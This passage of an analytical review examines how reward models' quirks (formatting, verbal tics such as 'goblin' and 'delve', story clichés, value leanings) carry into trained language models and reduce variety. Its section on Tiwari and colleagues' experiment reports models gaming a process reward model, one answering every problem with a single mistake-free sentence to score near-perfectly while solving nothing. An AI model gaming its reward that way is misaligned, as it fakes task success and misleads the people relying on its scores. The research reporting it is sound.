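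Leading companies keep their reward models private, but some of their language models can serve as judges. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version of an answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This suggests that evaluators from different companies can share a preference that people don't have. However, the companies have since replaced all three models, and GPT-4o wrote the answers that the judges compared.

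## Does a scoring quirk reach the trained model? Experiments and a traced case

A reward model's preferences affect users only if training passes them on to the language model. The most direct test is to alter the reward model, train a language model against it and see whether the language model's answers change to match. Researchers have done this with formatting, and OpenAI has traced an odd habit in ChatGPT to one of the rewards in its training.

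### Adding a preference to a reward model

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately trained reward models to prefer bold text or lists. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed those that contained the format. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in format and the formatted one was marked as the winner. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

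| Share of added pairs | Reward model chose bold text | Reward model chose the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not listed | 79.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, produced most of the preference for lists. The rest of the data had no lists, so nothing in it could counteract those pairs. In an ordinary dataset, where many comparisons involve lists, 100 such pairs would probably matter less.

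Zhang and colleagues first used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. This changes which answers users see without changing the language model. With N at 256 and a reward model that favored bold text and lists, the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest. If bold text alone decided the winner, a request for which the language model uses bold text in 1% of its answers would get a bold answer 92% of the time, so other differences between the answers must usually have mattered more.

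Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 that had only been through SFT and almost never used bold text. They trained it in three ways against a reward model that favored both formats. Offline DPO collects and scores all the answers before training begins. Iterative DPO works in rounds, with the partly trained model writing new answers for each one. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also scores new answers during training. The table includes two models other projects had trained from the same starting point with ordinary reward models.

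| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, added preference | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO, added preference | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO, added preference | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, ordinary reward model | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 7.9% | 57.4% |

The rounds probably matter because training can seldom reinforce a feature that few answers have. The DPO runs compared the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. If 0.4% of answers have bold text, only about 2% of these groups of five include one, assuming the answers are independent. Once the share reaches 4.2%, about 19% of groups do, so the next round can reward bold text far more often.

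The models in the last two rows trained against ordinary reward models and ended up with about as much formatting, so the added preference may not explain the large increases. Zhang and colleagues made a better comparison in a separate experiment, training copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by offline DPO with four different reward models. All four copies used more bold text and lists than before, even the one whose reward model had no added pairs. But the reward model with extra bold examples increased bold text more than the unaltered one did, so the added preference did reach the language model.

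### How much of a higher score is style?

When a model's scores rise during training, some of the gain may come from better answers and some from wording that scores well. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) estimated each part. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The reward came only from one of Skywork's process reward models, which score a solution step by step. On new problems, the model's average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers had these solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. The wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

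Rewording might lower the score of any solution, and Tiwari and colleagues did not test this on the untrained model's solutions. In a separate test with a larger version of the reward model, rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller version's scores drop by the same amount, style still accounts for about 38% of the gain.

The reward model would have passed an audit based on that separate test, because it seemed almost indifferent to wording. Either the smaller version is much more sensitive to wording, or training led the model to favored wordings that ordinary solutions seldom contain. In the second case, an audit of existing answers could miss the preference.

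The other 57% of the gain may not have come from better mathematics. The model never solved more than about 4% of the problems it trained on, and Tiwari and colleagues describe its solutions as elaborate but flawed. Scoring these solutions highly was an error by the reward model, not a quirk, but the experiment still shows that a model can learn a style from its evaluator without learning to do the task.

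Tiwari and colleagues also trained the same starting model against a process reward model from Qwen, using the score of a solution's worst step as the reward. The model learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," an extreme case of within-model sameness. Because the sentence contains no mistakes, it earned a nearly perfect score, even though the model solved nothing. The other copy, trained on the same problems, became long-winded. Different evaluators can therefore make two copies of one model write less like each other.

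### Equally accurate reward models with different favorites

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) showed that reward models can look interchangeable in tests and still lead training in different directions. The researchers trained five copies of T5, an older language model, from scratch, varying only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each copy, 25 in all, and repeated this for several tasks and model sizes.

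The largest reward models were almost equally accurate on unseen comparisons of chat answers, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Two random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models still agreed much more often than chance. In a summarization task, reinforcement learning made the disagreements worse, especially when the KL penalty was weak. As a model trained against one reward model, the other reward models agreed less and less with that one about how to rank the model's answers.

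Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The comparisons don't determine how a reward model should score answers unlike those in the data, so those scores depend on chance. If changing only the random seed can change which answers a reward model scores highest, reward models from two companies with different data and base models should differ at least as much.

However, some preferences appeared across seeds. In the chat data, about 8% of both the winning and the losing answers were in list format, so raters showed no overall preference for lists. With three of five reward models, reinforcement learning produced models that wrote about half of their answers as lists. The same happened with a model trained on the average score of all five. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging cancels reward models' independent errors but keeps the ones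 they share.

This may be the clearest experimental example of a quirk reaching a trained model. Several reward models favored lists even though the raters' choices gave no sign that they liked lists in general, and training made lists common. But nobody asked people to judge the final answers, so some of the lists may have been real improvements. The reward models also all learned from the same comparisons, whereas companies normally don't share theirs.

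Another result suggests that companies have a practical reason to keep their evaluators separate. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a version of Tülu 3 8B that had been through SFT only and averaged 54.1 on tests of skill. Reward models with benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to similar levels, close to the 60.3 of a Tülu model trained with DPO.

Reinforcement learning gave much worse results when the reward model came from a different line of models or had learned from different prompts, even with some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark. One of the mismatched lines was Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3. But in best-of-16 sampling, benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Best-of-N only selects from answers that the starting model already writes,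 while reinforcement learning can lead a model toward answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model and that it judges badly.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own models instead of using the finished reward model. A company that does this will have a reward model that inherits some habits from the company's own language model. That probably makes it easier for a habit to persist from one version to the next, and less likely that two companies' reward models have the same quirks.

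### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case from a commercial model is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026). After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

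The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses.

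The instructions alone could explain some of that, since a playful writer may well mention goblins. So OpenAI examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest that fits this percentage is 21. If there were 21 and each were a coin toss, creature answers would win at least this often about 1% of the time.

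The model also mentioned goblins when it wasn't given the Nerdy instructions, even though the Nerdy reward applied only to answers written with them. To learn why, OpenAI tracked the model during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. It concluded that the model had carried the habit over from answers with the instructions to answers without them.

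The habit could also spread through reused text, because developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as SFT examples for later training. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A frequent word is not always a tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for.

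OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

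### How strong is the case?

OpenAI could examine the rewards, the training data and the model during training, which outsiders normally can't. The evidence from the training run is especially useful because it shows the habit growing while the suspected reward was in use. But the model may have been learning from other rewards at the same time, and one of them could also have slightly favored creatures. To rule this out, OpenAI would have needed to train a second copy without the Nerdy reward.

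The comparison of scores also leaves open whether the reward favored goblins themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A counterfactual audit could replace each goblin with, say, a gardener and keep the rest of the answer. If the score fell, the reward would favor the creature itself. OpenAI also reports no human ratings of such pairs. The preference looks like a quirk, since a goblin metaphor is not obviously better than any other playful metaphor, but nobody has tested whether users would agree.

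OpenAI gives percentage changes without absolute rates, so we don't know how often goblins appeared. A rise of 175% could mean an increase from 4 responses per million to 11 per million, or from 4 per hundred to 11 per hundred. The first increase would be trivial, but regular users would find the second hard to miss.

The fixes don't cleanly test the cause either. Withdrawing the personality would have removed up to two thirds of the mentions even if the model had not changed. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a later decline could not show which mattered more. GPT-5.5 doesn't help separate the two, because it started training before OpenAI had dealt with either one. If reused examples were the main cause, removing the reward alone would have left much of the habit in place.

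An experiment that followed OpenAI's account supports the idea that a habit can spread beyond its original setting, but also suggests limits. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins, using SFT examples and no reward. They trained each model under one system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) and tested it under others. To measure how narrow the habit was, they subtracted the average rate of goblin mentions under the other prompts from the rate under the training prompt.

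A habit trained under a general prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, but one trained under a more distinctive prompt could stay largely confined to it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 15 training prompts and four habits, including flattery and cheating on coding tests. The more a prompt changed the model's internal activity before training, compared with having no system prompt, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. After training under a playful prompt, mentions of goblins were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others.

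This result and OpenAI's finding that mentions rose almost equally with and without the Nerdy instructions can both be true, because OpenAI measured proportional increases and Zhao and colleagues measured differences. Suppose the share of responses mentioning goblins rose from 0.5% to 5% with the Nerdy personality and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Both rates would have risen tenfold, but the mentions would still be 50 times as common in Nerdy responses. Such a habit is narrow by Zhao and colleagues' measure, but it could still produce many goblins outside the Nerdy personality, because 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses didn't use it.

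Zhao and colleagues also found that a habit learned under one prompt was less confined to that prompt if the model had first learned another habit without a system prompt. Companies train their models in many stages, so a reward for one personality may affect the rest of the model more than a single-stage experiment would suggest.

### "Delve" and similar words

The goblin habit is unusual because OpenAI could identify a particular reward behind it. The origin of better-known habits, such as overusing "delve" and "intricate", is less certain. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether such words come from human feedback. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B and had them write the rest. The base version used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the Instruct version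 used it 124.9 times. For "nuanced", the rates were 0.6 and 51.4. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of these more often than the human authors.

Some stage of training after the base model must therefore have favored these words. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause. The Instruct version had also been through SFT, but they argue that SFT is not known to cause overuse of words. OpenAI's later account gives a reason to doubt that argument, since SFT examples seem to have helped spread the goblins.

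Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like the words. They had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that used many of the favored words and one that used few. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices. People chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. That corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1, which the ideal solution with β = 0.1 would turn into odds of 2.6 to 1.

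The evidence for this slight preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs. They also ran an analysis that allows for this, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, a gap that could easily be chance. They report the result of this second analysis as highly significant, but the test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.

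The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, was also the opposite of what was expected. People chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may now recognize the word as a sign of AI writing. They had left "delve" and other notorious words out of the experiment for this reason. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), their earlier paper, found signs that raters treat "delve" differently from similar words. People's reactions today may therefore be a poor guide to what raters preferred before these words became famous.

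OpenAI examined a reward and a model in training but has no human ratings. Juzek and Ward do have ratings, but they did not examine a reward model or train a language model. If raters do prefer these words, a reward model's preference for them is not a quirk. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed evidence up to October 2026, regard the cause as unsettled and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

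The cases also differ in how they could affect the similarity between different companies' models. Earlier research, much of it about ChatGPT, had identified 32 words as typical of AI writing. Juzek and Ward found that Llama's Instruct version used 28 of them more than its base version did. OpenAI's and Meta's models therefore seem to have ended up with similar vocabulary. Raters with similar tastes could explain that, as could similar training text or example answers.

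The goblins came from a reward that only OpenAI used. They made its successive models more like one another but less like other companies' models. Because goblins are a rare image, they may have made a single model's metaphors more varied at first. They would make different companies' models alike only if other developers also rewarded creature words or trained on text written by OpenAI's models.

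## Other sources of sameness: base models, example data and shared origins

Measuring how varied a model's answers are after each stage of training can help separate the effect of raters' tastes from the effects of training text or example answers. Most companies release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI also released the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 and the data it trained them on.

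### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all from the same base model. Models in the Think line reason at length before answering, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks ranging from summarizing news to writing stories. They then averaged the cosine distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's distance.

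| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The models lost variety in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, the distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while a measure of how many different words and phrases the answers used rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

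The two lines lost variety at different stages partly because they were trained on different examples. The Think line's SFT used about 2.3 million examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, then had its own SFT on 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models. This second SFT restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so the Instruct line's 38% is the net loss after a partial recovery from a larger one.

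DPO then removed 37% of the Instruct line's remaining variety, but only 11% of the Think line's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' different starting points. They didn't train either model on the other's preference pairs, so the pairs may also have mattered. The two lines finished with nearly the same variety, so the small loss at DPO in the Think line doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

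RL-Zero may have kept its variety mostly because training changed it so little, which makes its 93% less encouraging. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Instruct's and Think's 97% of the time.

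### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right ones?

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the finished Instruct model. Among right answers alone, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. About a tenth of the drop was therefore a loss of variety among right answers, and the rest came from the model no longer writing so many different wrong programs.

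Karouzos and colleagues estimate that real narrowing made up 38% of the drop on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and 57% to 64% on math. On IFEval, it made up 83.4%. IFEval prompts require texts that follow checkable format rules but leave most of the content open, so answers that satisfy the rules can still differ a great deal.

These shares are rough. The researchers could compare right answers only where a model gave at least two, so the base model's figures come mostly from easier problems. Their published averages for the finished Think model would put the shares at about 65% for MBPP and 95% for IFEval. IFEval still has the larger share, but on these figures most of the loss on MBPP was also real narrowing.

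There is no such split for PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, many of them about values or controversies. Both lines lost 78% of their variety on its prompts. SFT accounted for 75 points of the loss in the Think line and 65 in the Instruct line. A judge still preferred the finished models' answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time.

Answers with similar embeddings can still express different opinions, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured whether each model's answers contradicted one another. The base model's answers contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, as did the Think model's, while the Instruct model's agreed slightly more. The researchers could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected a range of views or just inconsistency.

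### Evaluators behind the examples

The Olmo results suggest that most of the sameness comes from SFT, but they are weak evidence about models that train mainly on a reward model's scores. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relied largely on rewards that a program can check, and no evaluator picked the winning answer in many of its DPO pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote the winning answer in 125,000 pairs and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the losing one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 came from longer conversations.

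Evaluators could still have caused much of the loss at SFT, because they had already shaped the models that wrote the examples. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in half of its metaphors, and an evaluator's preference raises this to 95% in another company's model. If Olmo is trained on thousands of that model's metaphors, it will move toward 95% too. Someone measuring Olmo after each training stage would attribute the change to SFT, even though it began with an evaluator.

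The opposite mistake is also possible, because DPO can teach a habit that no evaluator favored. In the unjudged pairs, any difference between the larger Qwen model's answers and the smaller one's counts as a preference. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, describes a bias toward longer answers in both kinds of pairs. The winning answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the losing one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the unjudged pairs.

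DPO also more than doubled how often the model went along with what users said. Training only on the unjudged pairs produced more of this behavior than training only on the GPT-judged ones. Someone who saw only the finished model might well have attributed both habits to a judge.

### Were the base models already alike?

SFT might also reveal preferences that a model learned from its original training text. Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) tested this with metaphors. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of mostly human-written answers that includes no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors about unrelated topics to teach the format. The trained model had a clear favorite image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but not for hope. None of the images for these topics had appeared in the added metaphors.

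They then added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, but the sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up food images at all. After training on "Time is a sandwich", it still compared time to a river 48% of the time.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. In their follow-up, however, a model learned an implausible metaphor from only five to seven copies, which contradicts the claim that SFT can't introduce a preference. A commercial dataset with a million examples from a few models could easily repeat a metaphor that often. The experiment also wasn't completely free of evaluators, because Claude wrote the added metaphors and a reward model helped choose which version of the trained model to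 keep.

Their test of base models is more direct. When they gave a base model only the beginning of a metaphor about time, its completions varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, the completions became much more uniform. The table shows each base model's most common image with the second prompt.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
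|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three base models favor the same metaphors for doubt and language, so some of the sameness between companies' models probably exists before SFT. But two of the three most often compare time to a thief, whereas the finished models in Schaeffer and colleagues' count overwhelmingly compared it to a river. Later training may have made the river metaphor more common, or the difference may come from the prompt. When Fortier and colleagues included nature metaphors as examples in a prompt, the base models' own metaphors shifted toward nature.

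Base models may also show evaluators' influence, because their training text can include chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to become repetitive.

### Disagreement about the decisive stage

Studies of other models disagree about which stage narrows them most. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is roughly how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. If *H* is the entropy of the texts a model might write (a measure of how unpredictable they are) and *N* is their length in tokens, the branching factor is

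$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A model that always chose between two equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 2 and could write 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ten-token texts. With a branching factor of 4, it could write more than a million.

Finished Llama models generally had a branching factor between a half and a fifth of that of their base models. At the start of an answer it could be a tenth, and in one case it fell from 12 to 1.2. In an open training project with separate stages, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. At those rates, SFT would divide the effective number of possible ten-token texts by about 230, and preference optimization would divide it by only about 2. In Olmo 2, an earlier series from the Allen Institute, SFT reduced the branching factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter version (42.3% against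 20.5%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter version (14.9% against 25.6%).

Yang and colleagues think the narrow patterns already exist in base models. They had a large base model write answers, and whenever it was unsure how to continue, a small finished model supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. "Sure! Happy to help." had a similar effect in the metaphor experiment, though here the words came from a model that evaluators had helped to shape. The branching factor can also fall without any loss of good ideas, because it falls when a model stops wandering off topic or settles on one wording for the same idea.

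In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes this sameness to DPO. Liu asked models each factual question ten times and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group. For Zephyr, an open model, the share was 0% in the base version, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But it was only 0.5% for the fully trained Tülu 3, so DPO doesn't always have this effect.

The choice of measure matters even more. In Liu's main test, the answers to 40% of questions all fell into one group when they were grouped by shared word pairs, compared with 79% when they were grouped by embeddings. Answers to factual questions should often agree, so these figures are little evidence of how alike metaphors or stories are.

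Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that neither stage of training causes the typical AI style. The study measured how often models used 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", compared with ordinary text. It found no significant difference between any of four base models and its finished version in how far they departed from ordinary text. But the average use of these features, relative to ordinary text, rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% from base to finished model in three of the pairs, and fell by 14% in the fourth. A few extreme features dominate each average, so the test could easily have missed a large difference.

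One of Mahapatra's results suggests that a verbal habit can begin in pretraining. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the phrase appeared in the comparison text, the highest ratio of any model in the study. Its training text may already have contained a lot of chatbot writing.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Old human habits could explain the metaphors, but they can't explain some of the details that recur in stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% mentioned a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

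To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched contemporary novels and the training data of Olmo 3, the series that includes one of their four models. The table shows how often two of the words appear per million words of text.

| Text | "Elias" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the original training text | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in later training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |
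| The models' stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |

They found 78,958 stories in the data for SFT and later stages, and 3,053 of them (about 4%) contained one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This is a more specific lead than most accounts of mode collapse offer, because it identifies the documents from which the model could have learned its habit.

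Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning answer in each DPO pair, so the rising share does not show that evaluators favored these stories. If Elias appears just as often in the losing answers, the pairs did not reward using the name. They also did not remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model, so they have shown where the words appear but not that these examples caused the habit.

In theory, an evaluator's preference could turn such a small share into a large one. Raising the share of stories with one of these words from 3% to 88.3% multiplies the odds by about 240. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution makes that change if stories with these words score just 0.55 higher, a gap that corresponds to 63% of raters preferring them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and that this leaves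 the lighthouse stories. A preference for safe stories would be a judgment of quality, not a quirk, even if it also made Elias more common.

But the model may not have amplified the words that much. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about cartoons or video games, presumably written for specific requests that left no room for a lighthouse keeper. Hamilton and Mimno's requests gave no details. If most of the training examples with equally open requests feature Elias or a lighthouse, the model could be copying them faithfully. Comparing the models' stories with only the open-request examples would be fairer.

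Other evidence suggests that models' tendency to repeat names matters more than which names they repeat. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Under ordinary prompts, two characters chosen at random from one set of a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. The favorite names depended on the model and the language, and when the researchers banned the usual names, the models began to overuse new ones. A reward model's preference for "Elias" can't explain that shift, but it could result from training that concentrates probability on whatever name is most likely.

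### Why different companies' models agree

Shared web text is the simplest explanation for similarities between models, and it works well for familiar images such as a shadow for doubt. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) examined 1.1 million poems and found that all 16 of its open models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Shared web text may also explain this habit. But it is a poor explanation for "Elias", unless the text is recent and chatbots wrote much of it.

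Models with the same base can have different habits, as the two DeepSeek models in the One-Word Census did. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studied systems built from the same model and found that sharing more of its parameters did not reliably make their results more alike. Systems that kept 99.92% of the parameters unchanged were about as similar to each other as systems whose parameters were all retrained. The paper did not examine writing style, but it is a reason not to assume that a shared base is enough to make models write alike.

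Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can spread habits between companies. Olmo 3 learned from models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, so it could have acquired Elias from any of them. The spread of goblins into OpenAI's later SFT data shows how this might happen within one company. Distillation should make a model resemble its particular teachers, so models with different teachers can still differ. Matthews and Hamilton found that Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Because Gemma models of different sizes share the habit, it probably comes from Google's data or training methods.

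Developers may also use the same preference datasets. Of the 341 stories that Hamilton and Mimno found in UltraFeedback, 13.8% contained one of the 11 words, compared with 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They think all current models have probably used the preference data in which these words appear. That is plausible for open models, but outsiders can't check it for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

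Of these explanations, only a common judge requires evaluators to share quirks. GPT models labeled UltraFeedback, many of the Tülu project's comparisons and nearly half of the pairs for Olmo 3's Instruct line. Any quirk those judges share could have reached all three datasets and the models trained on them. But the datasets also share authors, because language models wrote many of the answers. Two models trained on UltraFeedback might resemble each other because GPT-4 chose the winning answers, or because both were trained on the same winning answers.

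Researchers could separate these causes by training eight models, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of SFT examples and two judges, but none of these studies did so. The judges would have to score new answers written by the models, so that models with the same judge would not also train on the same text. If models with the same judge gave more similar answers than models with the same base or the same examples, that would be strong evidence that judges make models alike.

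## Do evaluators push models toward the same opinions?

A shared judge could make models' opinions more alike, as well as their metaphors. To test this, researchers have to measure which way each model leans, how consistently it does so, and whether other models lean the same way. If two companies' models each support a ban on cars in city centers in 95% of their answers, their answers will agree about 90% of the time, compared with less than 10% if one model supports the ban that often and the other opposes it that often. Models can also be alike without leaning either way, if they all present the arguments on both sides and don't choose one.

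### Love and freedom

In the optimal-token study, Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. They call this method exhaustive token search. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including emoji, computer code and pieces of words in many languages. The ranking covers every one-token answer, so it doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought to test. But the method works only for very short answers, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

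Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern was general. They used ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. They classified the answers with psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

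The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a gap that size means a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The families also had a good deal in common. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

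The difference already existed in the language models from which developers built the reward models. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that the base versions of Gemma and Llama gave to the same words. They also rearranged the ideal solution of reinforcement learning to express the difference between two models as a reward:

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \text{constant}$$

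This is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 if training ran perfectly. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios that make no practical difference, so the researchers weighted each logarithm by the token's average probability in the two models. When they compared a small Gemma model with a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

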